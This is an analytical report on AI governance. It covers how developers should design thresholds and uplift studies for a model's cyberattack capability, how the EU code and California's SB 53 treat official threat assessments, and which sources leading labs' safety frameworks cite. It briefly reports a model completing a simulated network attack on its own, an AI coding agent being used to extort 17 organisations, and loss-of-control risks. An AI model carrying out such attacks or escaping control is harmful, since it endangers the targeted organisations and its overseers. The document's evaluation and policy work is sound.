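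A developer could instead set two thresholds, following NIST's advice to begin with cheap tests. In the first test, the model works on its own to attack an undefended practice network. The developer moves on to the second test if the upper end of the 95% interval for the model's success rate is 10% or higher. The threshold is low because criminals can try more than once. At 10% per attempt, a group that attacked five similar networks would have a 41% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

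Under this rule, a clean result requires more than ten attempts. If a model failed all ten, the upper end of its interval would still be 28%, and bringing that below 10% would take 35 failures with no successes. Mythos Preview clearly goes on to the second test, because even the lower end of its interval is just above 10%.

The second test is an uplift study on a defended practice network. Participants are as skilled as the criminal group. Some use the new model, and the others use existing tools, including older AI models. The developer strengthens its safeguards if the new model raises the rate of completed intrusions by at least 20 percentage points. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% needs about 90 participants in each group. Few developers will want to pay for that, but a developer that runs a smaller study should treat an unclear result as a reason to strengthen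 its safeguards.

The April result is now dated too. Newer models have beaten UK AISI's Zero Energy test, which has strong security controls, so a developer with a comparable model should start with the second test.

### A model citation entry

The threat model should have an entry for each official document it uses. This is the one for the source of the scenario:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | NCSC, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* |
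| Version and date | January 2024. The NCSC published newer assessments in May 2025 and in 2026. |
| Standing | The agency's own assessment, which places no duty on developers |
| What we took | Organised crime as a middle-skill attacker, and the five stages of an attack |
| What we changed | We dropped the grades for AI's help at each stage, added a ransom demand and set our own scale for severity. |
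| Why | The forecast period ended in January 2026. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that a model had completed a simulated network attack alone. The assessment has no scale for severity. |
| What we left out | States and hacktivists, which have their own threat profiles |

The company should add the date it last checked for a newer version. It should also say that some of the evidence is secret, because the NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. The NIST draft and the AISI test need separate entries, since the company took a method from one and a measurement from the other.

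### Faults a reviewer can find

A reviewer can find some faults without technical knowledge. If a developer cites a whole document, the reviewer should ask which passage the developer used. The reviewer can also compare the document's headings with the developer's list of threats to see what was left out, then look for the reasons. A citation with no "what we changed" field often means the developer took nothing specific enough to change.

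A mismatch between the attacker and the test is harder to notice. A threat profile might describe a moderately skilled criminal group, while the system card reports how a model performed alone or how much it helped experts. The reviewer should compare the descriptions of the attacker and the test participants and ask the developer to explain any difference.

Developers should report the number of attempts beside each percentage. A reviewer can then calculate the confidence interval in a minute and check whether the developer's conclusion would still hold at the worse end. If the card gives only a percentage, the reviewer should ask for the number of attempts before accepting any claim that the model is below a threshold.

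The reviewer should check when the developer set its threshold, because a developer that had already seen the results could have put the limit just above the model's score. An earlier version of the safety framework will usually show whether the threshold was set before the results. Earlier system cards can also show whether the developer compares each model only with the one before it. If so, the reviewer should add up the gains over several releases.

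Finally, a reviewer should trace important evidence to its origin. If Anthropic cited Jackson and colleagues for the case of the 17 organisations, it would be citing its own investigation through a university paper. The account could still be accurate, but the paper would add no independent support.

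## When law requires developers to take official assessments into account

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to keep citation entries of this kind. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier models both require some attention to outside documents, but neither obliges a company to start its threat model from a particular government assessment.

The effect of a legal duty to take an official assessment into account depends largely on whether developers must consider the assessment, explain departures from it, or follow it. A developer that must only consider it can read it and change nothing. One that must explain departures has to give its reasons in writing, but only a duty to follow the assessment determines what the developer does.

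| Instrument | What the developer must do | Who can check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Take input on thresholds, including from its home government "as appropriate" | The public, and governments that receive further details | None |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter, July 2025 | Consider information from certain official bodies and describe how it identified risks | The EU's AI Office | Fines and other measures under the AI Act |
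| California's SB 53, on standards | Describe its approach to incorporating standards, and comply with its own framework | The public and the state's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 53, on incident reports | Follow a federal document that the state has designated, if the developer chooses this route | The state's Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |

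### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". Each also promised that, in the most extreme cases, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

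The UK government announced that companies would take input on these thresholds from trusted actors, "including home governments as appropriate". A private conversation with an official could count as input, and each company can decide what is appropriate. Companies don't have to read a published assessment or explain why they disagree with it.

The companies also have different home governments. Naver and Samsung are South Korean, Zhipu.ai is Chinese, and the Technology Innovation Institute is in Abu Dhabi. If their governments gave them different advice, two companies could set different thresholds and both keep the promise.

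Outsiders may never learn what that advice was. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces text that commits companies to being publicly transparent unless that would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. Companies "should still share" the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments.

### What the EU code requires

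The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they are doing so by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act but can show this by other means.

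The passage closest to a duty to use official assessments is Measure 2.1 of the safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted for the Commission. A signatory has to compile a list of risks that its model could pose. In doing so, it must take into account "any other relevant information communicated directly or via public releases" by these bodies:

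- the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI
- the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts
- other initiatives "endorsed for this purpose by the AI Office", with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as the example

The Scientific Panel is an EU body that advises the AI Office. It is separate from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose reports would count under this wording only if the AI Office endorsed the UN panel as a source or passed on its findings. A test result that UK AISI publishes alone may not count as information from the network, even though UK AISI is a member.

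The chapter doesn't name the NCSC or DHS assessments, or the *International AI Safety Report*, although Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups. Any of these assessments could become relevant if the AI Office endorsed it or sent it to signatories. A signatory might also find them in a literature review, one of the code's suggested methods for gathering information that isn't about a specific model. But the chapter leaves the breadth and depth of that search to what is "appropriate for the systemic risk", and it doesn't list any reports that a signatory must read.

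A signatory must use the official information it has gathered when it writes scenarios for each risk, works out the pathways to harm, and estimates how probable and severe the harm would be. It must then take all this into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code calls the work on pathways "systemic risk modelling", because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.

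The signatory reports the results to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, although the office can allow up to 15 more business days. The report must describe how the company identified its risks and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

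### Where the code asks for reasons

Measure 2.1 mainly requires signatories to consider official sources. A signatory that rejects a warning from the Scientific Panel has to describe its process to the AI Office, but the code doesn't require it to respond to each official source individually.

The code is much stricter about protecting models from theft. Its appendix lists specific security measures, such as encrypting a model's parameters. A signatory may replace most of these with its own, but it must justify to the AI Office how each substitute achieves the same objective. In effect, the appendix is a reference baseline for security. In the same part of the report, the signatory explains how far its security matches relevant standards or guidance, and here the code does name an outside document, the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*.

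The code is also unusually precise about who might steal a model. A signatory's security must protect against, among others, outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. These attackers have major cyberattack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The code has no similar description of a person who misuses a model to build a weapon or attack a network, so each signatory must write its own.

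Signatories have much less freedom over the broad categories of risk. Whatever other sources they consult, they must assess the risks of CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Annex B of the UK's 2023 paper omits loss of control, and NIST's draft AI 800-1 covers only misuse, while the code's CBRN category covers "attacks or accidents". A signatory that based its threat model on either document alone would fall short of the code.

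A signatory must also update its report to the AI Office if developments suggest that its risk assessment is "materially inaccurate". An official assessment could provide evidence of this, particularly if it showed that a barrier the company had relied on no longer held.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can, among other things, request information, obtain access to models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI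 Code of Practice now available*).

On 9 September 2026, five weeks after the powers took effect, the European Commission's page on the code mentioned no enforcement action. This is weak evidence that there had been none, because the Commission could have announced a case elsewhere or requested information from a company privately.

Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company is safe from enforcement. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory that ignored an official warning about its model could not rely on its signature alone as a defence.

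### What METR's example framework shows

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025 version) shows how a company might put Measure 2.1 into practice. It is written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU code. The developer reviews risks using, among other things, "information from AI regulatory bodies and AI research institutes", such as the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and the international network.

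That closely follows the code, but a reader can't tell which documents the developer used or what it took from them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a version based on an earlier draft of the code, says the developer's practices "draw inspiration from" the *International AI Safety Report* and the G7's AI principles, but is no clearer about what the developer took from either.

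A different sentence in the August version is more useful. The imaginary developer promises to list in its model cards the risks it considered and its "reasons for including or excluding them". A company that kept this promise could show how it had used an official assessment, as in this invented passage:

We reviewed the cyberattack section of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which says that AI systems often failed during long operations. Our model completed such operations in our tests, so we did not rely on that limit. We added attacks that the model carries out alone to our list of scenarios.

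The passage would fit a model card because it states the finding, the departure from it and the reason. A reviewer could compare the passage with the report and ask to see the tests.

METR also gives an example in which an imaginary developer explains why it narrowed a risk. The developer sets a threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. It leaves out radiological weapons because it expects them to cause few deaths, and nuclear weapons because the materials would be extremely hard for attackers to get. A reader can dispute either reason, and the AI Office might too, because the code lists radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that signatories must assess. METR warns that its example may not fully comply with the code.

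METR uses companies' own judgements to make the biological threshold measurable. A developer presumes that its model has reached the threshold if the model performs about as well on proxy tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose makers had decided that these models might have reached a similar threshold. This is practical, but it means that a framework written to fit an official code can still take its main reference point from other developers.

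### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) binds companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

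California's statute requires companies only to describe their approach to standards and to using third parties. Some summaries make this duty sound stronger. The Governor of California (2025) announced that companies must describe how they have "incorporated" standards, which implies that they have adopted some. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* goes further and says that frameworks "must show alignment" with standards and include independent assessments. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

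The law doesn't list any standards. The legislature also found that major developers had already made publishing a safety framework "an industry best practice", so a company could partly meet the duty by citing a practice it helped to establish.

The legislature was more specific about harm, defining a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The British threat assessments have no such thresholds, so a developer could use the statute's to judge severity. The harm must also come from a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight. A ransomware attack that criminals direct themselves with a model's help would therefore fall outside the cyber part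 of the definition, however much damage it did.

The definition also affects claims about marginal risk. It excludes information that people could already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model of the kind the law covers, so a developer can't use this exclusion by pointing out that an older chatbot gives the same answer. A model could therefore add little risk by NIST's comparison, which counts existing models, and still fall within California's definition.

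### Why naming a management standard is enough

Suppose a company writes in its framework, "We manage AI risk in line with ISO/IEC 42001 and review our system every year." ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular checks an organisation uses to govern its AI work. If the sentence is true, the company has described how it approaches an international standard, so it has a good case that it has met the first of California's ten requirements.

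That sentence doesn't specify who might attack, how skilled they might be, or how much damage they could do. Under a management standard, a company must have a process for assessing risks, but it chooses which risks to assess, so two developers could both meet the standard even if only one had ever considered biological weapons.

Documents that describe threats, such as the NCSC's assessments and the *International AI Safety Report*, generally aren't standards, so a company can satisfy the duty on standards without reading them. The company must also describe how it defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, which means it has to address threats to some extent, but it may define those thresholds without using any official source.

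Management standards are still useful because outsiders can use them to check whether the company held the reviews it promised. But they can't replace a threat assessment, so a reviewer who sees a management standard cited should look for the threats elsewhere in the framework.

### How a voluntary citation becomes enforceable

SB 53's strongest effect on official assessments comes indirectly, through its requirement that large developers comply with their own published frameworks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promises in its framework to start from the attackers in NIST AI 800-1 and explain any it leaves out, California can enforce that promise, even though the NIST draft is voluntary.

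If the company drops the promise or makes any other material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed to have used an official assessment it had never read would have difficulty meeting that exception.

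Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. An outsider can compare the framework with the company's system cards but may not see the threat model. Employees who manage serious safety risks are better placed to notice a broken promise, and the law protects them if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

These rules give companies a reason to write vaguely. A company can easily break a promise to address every threat in a named document, so it is safer to write "We draw on relevant government publications," which is almost impossible to violate. The maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the fine may deter companies less than the publicity of a lawsuit. But a cautious lawyer would still prefer the vague sentence, and the duty on standards gives the company little reason to be more precise.

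SB 53 makes an outside document binding only for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document is treated as meeting the state's reporting rules, but it violates California law if it then breaks the document's requirements. A state can therefore attach legal consequences to federal guidance, though this provision covers reports of past incidents, not the threats a company should prepare for.

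New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. A developer subject to either should check whether the text refers to standards or to threat assessments, and whether the developer must follow them or only describe its approach.

### Whether a law should name an assessment

Legislators have good reasons not to name a particular document in a statute. If California had named NIST AI 800-1, its law would now depend on an unfinished draft. Any assessment can also become outdated before legislators can amend the law. Governments and companies would also have much more reason to fight over an assessment's wording if it had legal force.

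The EU's method avoids some of these problems. The AI Office can endorse a new source without anyone rewriting the code, and signatories must then consider it. The main weakness is that signatories can meet this requirement with little effort, and it is hard to check whether they have.

The AI Office could address this by treating threats more like security measures. It would choose a few current assessments, and if a signatory left out a major threat described in them, it would explain why in its confidential report. A signatory could still dispute an assessment, but it would have to give the AI Office its evidence.

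## What developers' published documents cite

Three of the leading AI developers cite no government AI risk assessment in their 2026 safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) do not cite the UK's 2023 paper, the DHS report, NIST AI 800-1, the *International AI Safety Report* or the NCSC's cyber assessments.

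The count covers only those three frameworks. It leaves out OpenAI's and Anthropic's second frameworks, the frameworks of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Mistral, G42 and Naver, and every company's latest system card, so it can't show how rare such citations are across the industry.

### Official documents in the three frameworks

The companies do refer to some other official documents. The next table sorts these references by what the company uses them for.

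| Use | OpenAI, 28 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a scenario | None | None | None |
| Source of a threshold or definition | A US health agency's class of biological agents, and an appendix to the EU code | None | None |
| Prescribed method | The EU code and California's SB 53, as legal requirements | None | None |
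| General acknowledgement | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A UK government paper on safety practices | None, apart from a footnote about SB 53 |
| Any of the five assessments | None | None | None |

OpenAI names NIST's framework and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that inform its approach. It doesn't say which parts it used, so a reader can't tell what OpenAI would do differently without these standards.

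OpenAI cites the EU code much more precisely. It reviews its report on its most capable models every six months, and it won't consider an update necessary if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under Appendix 2.2 of the code. Anyone can look up the appendix and check whether OpenAI applied it correctly.

OpenAI's highest tier for weapons risks refers to a classification by a health agency, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The tier covers, among other things, a model that lets an expert develop a threat "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent". The CDC's own term is Category A, which includes anthrax and smallpox. OpenAI's evaluators can use the CDC's list as an official standard of severity, but they still have to judge whether a new agent would be as dangerous as the ones on it. The list doesn't cover who might use such an agent or how AI could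 help them.

Google DeepMind cites only one official document, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, in a footnote about the "broader conversation" on safety frameworks. The UK government published it for the Bletchley summit alongside its paper on risks. The footnote's other five links lead to METR, OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and, twice, Anthropic. *Emerging processes* describes safety practices for companies, so Google DeepMind is citing the government on how to run a safety policy, not on which threats to prepare for.

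Anthropic mentions SB 53 mainly to explain why its policy doesn't use the law's definitions. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and Anthropic leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents.

### Official wording without a citation

A search for titles misses some official influence. OpenAI's four categories of systemic risk are the four that the EU code requires: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI also uses the code's phrase "attacks or accidents" for CBRN risks. Its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and SB 53 names the same crimes. OpenAI names the code and SB 53 in its introduction but doesn't credit them beside these definitions.

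Developers don't always copy legal wording exactly. California's law covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, while OpenAI's definition mentions "greater than 50 fatalities". Both also use a figure of $1 billion in damage. OpenAI presents its figures as part of a broader idea of severe harm, so an attack that killed ten people and injured 200 might still qualify. The published definition doesn't make this clear, so a reviewer would need to ask OpenAI.

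Meta's older framework also uses official wording. Meta applied the framework to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", a phrase that closely resembles the definition of frontier AI in the UK's 2023 paper. Meta said the framework was in line with the Seoul commitments. A government definition can therefore reach a company's policy through an agreement between the two, without the company citing the original document.

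Meta has since replaced that framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it announced on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework currently focuses on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep legal compliance separate from their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) calls a different document, the Preparedness Framework, the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

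Anthropic made a similar division shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its Frontier Compliance Framework addresses SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company considers best practice. The compliance framework covers cyber offence, but the July 2026 version of the voluntary policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a reader of that policy alone might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no process for them.

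OpenAI seems to use official wording mainly because of the law. Its most specific official references are to rules it has to follow or has agreed to follow. Official sources are likewise more likely to appear in Anthropic's compliance framework than in its voluntary policy, though Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement where the framework's descriptions of threats come from.

### The outside source that developers do use

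Google DeepMind's safety framework makes proper use of a report by RAND, an American research organisation that is not part of the government. The report is about protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and sets out security levels according to how capable the attackers are.

Google DeepMind says it adopts the goals and principles of RAND's levels but not their concrete measures. It justifies this by quoting RAND's warning that those measures are not a complete standard. It also creates a "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's second level. For models that could speed up AI research, it says RAND's levels weren't designed for the purpose but are the most useful reference available.

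Readers can see what the company took, left out and added, and why. They can also disagree with a particular choice, for instance by arguing that a certain model needs protection against states. A reference baseline is supposed to work this way, but none of the three frameworks contains anything comparable for the threats in a government assessment.

Anthropic also uses RAND's security levels, but more loosely. For the most dangerous capabilities, it recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth level. The right level also depends on the strongest plausible attackers not restrained by a credible safety regime.

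### How the companies describe an attacker

Without a shared baseline, companies describe similar attackers in different ways. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects passages from twelve companies' policies. The next table combines three of these passages with the newer texts from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All six concern help with biological weapons, and some also cover other weapons.

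| Company | Attacker | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Help create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it |
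| Microsoft, as quoted by METR | A "medium-skilled actor", for example with a STEM education | Help develop and deliver a known threat |
| G42, as quoted by METR | Someone with "only introductory biology experience" | Enable them to develop a biological weapon |
| Magic, as quoted by METR | A "non-expert malicious actor" | Enable them to make a viable pandemic agent |

Five of these descriptions are about education or skill, while Google DeepMind's is about resources. Whether a well-funded amateur or a poorly funded biologist fits the description would therefore depend on the company. Two companies could both report that their models were below the threshold and mean different things.

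Each company also compares its models with a different alternative. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. NIST's draft recommends counting existing models among the alternatives, so all three companies depart from this recommendation in their thresholds, without discussing it.

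Companies may have a good reason to keep the comparison fixed at 2021, since it stops them from staying under the threshold by releasing a series of models that each add a little. But they do consider newer models when deciding whether to accept a risk. Google DeepMind's framework says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

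### What a baseline would have made them explain

NIST's appendix on biological misuse describes a scientist with advanced training who works alone. OpenAI's tiers don't clearly cover this person. The second tier covers novices and known threats. The third covers experts who develop novel threats, as well as models that can carry out the whole process themselves. A model that only "lowers barriers to experts" belongs in the lowest tier, so a model that greatly helped a trained scientist with a known pathogen might stay there.

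OpenAI may have concluded that such a scientist needs little help, or that too few would try. Either conclusion could be right, because experts disagree about which attackers AI helps most. If OpenAI had used NIST's appendix as a baseline, it would have had to explain its choice.

It is similarly unclear which of OpenAI's tiers covers some cyberattacks. OpenAI's examples for its lowest cyber tier include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". A criminal's extortion of 17 organisations with an AI coding agent in 2025 seems to fit. It might also belong in the second tier, which covers models that remove obstacles that keep small organisations from expanding their attacks. A company that started from the NCSC's assessments, which emphasise ransomware, would have reason to say which tier applies.

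Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", but it doesn't specify a type of attacker. The threshold could use the NCSC's three groups of attackers. Google DeepMind says that it has developed specific scenarios for each kind of risk. The framework doesn't describe these scenarios, but they may already specify attackers.

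OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical threats. It says it does less on nuclear weapons because the necessary knowledge is extensive and classified, and because attackers would struggle to get fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI cites no official source for these reasons, but a reader can check each one against official sources.

### What reviews of the frameworks have found

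METR's review identifies what twelve companies' policies have in common. In December 2025, nine set capability thresholds, and all twelve described safeguards for released models. METR prints passages from the EU code and SB 53 beside the companies' text, which lets readers compare the policies with legal requirements. The passages don't show where a company got the threats its policy covers.

METR's list of threats allows a rough comparison with the official assessments. Biological or chemical weapons appear in eleven of the twelve policies. Cyberattacks appear in ten, or eleven if Cohere's entry on malicious software counts. Naver and xAI list loss of control by name, and Google DeepMind listed misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. No policy lists labour market effects, which have their own section in the *International AI Safety Report*.

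This overlap is weak evidence that companies used the assessments, because anyone worried about dangerous AI would probably think of biological weapons and hacking. The omissions aren't strong evidence that companies didn't use them, either. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say their frameworks cover only the most severe risks and other policies cover the rest, which is a reasonable explanation for leaving out jobs.

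Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, produced the most detailed scoring. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score, supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

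Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which they called the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
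| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk identification, the area most relevant to government assessments, had the lowest median. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, since they tended to start from fixed categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks. An outside list would help only if it contained something the company had overlooked. The NCSC's material on attacks against AI systems themselves might help a company that considers only malicious users.

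Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies can get little help with this from government assessments, which generally set no such limit. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't set one either, because it doesn't specify how likely a catastrophic event must be before a company has to act.

The criteria behind these scores follow a risk management framework that SaferAI's own researchers helped develop, so a company that prefers another approach could lose marks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. They grade whether a company has made commitments, so a high score doesn't show that it chose the right threats. The scores are also out of date for at least three companies, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and Google DeepMind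 and Meta published new versions that April.

### Why the assessments are missing

One possible explanation is that the government documents are too general. Companies would then prefer more detailed outside sources, and to some extent they do. RAND's levels, the CDC's list and the appendix to the EU code all give evaluators something definite to apply.

But the NCSC's January 2024 assessment is also fairly definite, and none of the three companies cites it. OpenAI's choice between NIST documents is even harder to explain this way, because it cites the general Risk Management Framework but not AI 800-1, which has a detailed procedure for the kind of threat modelling OpenAI does. A better explanation may be that lawyers prefer to cite final documents, and AI 800-1 is still a draft, written under an executive order that the president has since revoked.

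Private consultation could explain some of the missing citations to government assessments. OpenAI says that it incorporates feedback from the US government, the European Commission and other agencies "where appropriate", and Google DeepMind says it may engage governments. Neither says what it learned or changed after consulting them. This explanation is most convincing for nuclear weapons. OpenAI writes that their development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context" and plans to consult national security experts. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, because a company that gets private briefings could still cite the NCSC's public papers.

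Companies might also cite government tests of their models in place of government assessments, but this explains very little of what is missing from the frameworks. Anthropic's system cards name UK AISI, the US institute and the NNSA. However, testing whether a model can help with a chemical weapon doesn't identify the other risks that belong on a company's list.

The strongest evidence supports the simpler explanation that companies rely mainly on their own work and on one another's. Google DeepMind lists "internal risk taxonomies, internal expertise and relevant external research" among its sources for identifying risks. OpenAI starts with its own research. In the 2026 document it had to write for regulators, OpenAI reused its Preparedness Framework's threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. The wording is almost identical to the version METR had quoted from the framework,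 including the comparison with tools from 2021.

Timing can't explain why government risk assessments are still missing from the companies' documents. Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023, about a month before the UK's paper, but the policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, while governments and international bodies published one assessment after another. Anthropic (2026) explains many of the changes on its website, and a changelog in the policy gives further reasons. Neither mentions a government risk assessment, though both refer readers elsewhere for the reasons behind the February 2026 rewrite. Timing explains even less in Google DeepMind's case, because its first version came out in May 2024, after the UK's paper.

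Governments have often drawn on companies' work. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. NIST's first draft of AI 800-1 also referred to several of them. Anthropic expects this to continue. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and share them with policymakers. A company in this position may think it has little to learn from a government document.

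The frameworks don't show whether developers rely on internal work because of their expertise or because it is convenient. A developer's biologists and security specialists may write better threat models than a ministry could. But a company that chooses which threats to assess doesn't have to explain why it left out threats that others identified. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and that several measured their risk relative to competitors. This is consistent with companies wanting to avoid firm commitments, although technical uncertainty could produce the same wording.

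This evidence suggests that the three companies leave out government assessments mainly because they rely on their own work, and that OpenAI includes official wording mainly because of the law. The assessments are probably also easier to ignore because they are general.

### What a missing citation leaves open

A company can use a document without naming it. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons refers to "reference scenarios" that the framework doesn't describe. The company's staff could have taken them from a government assessment or a private briefing, or devised them themselves, and readers can't tell which from the published text.

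Anthropic's sources may appear in its Risk Reports, which it has promised to publish every three to six months. Each report must describe the company's threat models and its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Anthropic may remove sensitive passages but must disclose that it has done so. A reviewer checking whether Anthropic used a government assessment can start with these reports, then ask the company about any threat that appears in the assessment but not in the reports.

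A missing citation doesn't show that a company has neglected a threat. OpenAI cites no official assessment of loss of control, but it has three tiers for that risk. The UK's Annex B doesn't include loss of control, so a developer that followed it too closely would have had a weaker threat model.

Anyone repeating the count should record the version of each framework, because companies revise them often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind lists its versions on a web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, which makes them easier to check. The search should also include footnotes and links. The title of the British paper that Google DeepMind cites appears only in a web address, with hyphens between the words, so an ordinary search for the title would miss it.
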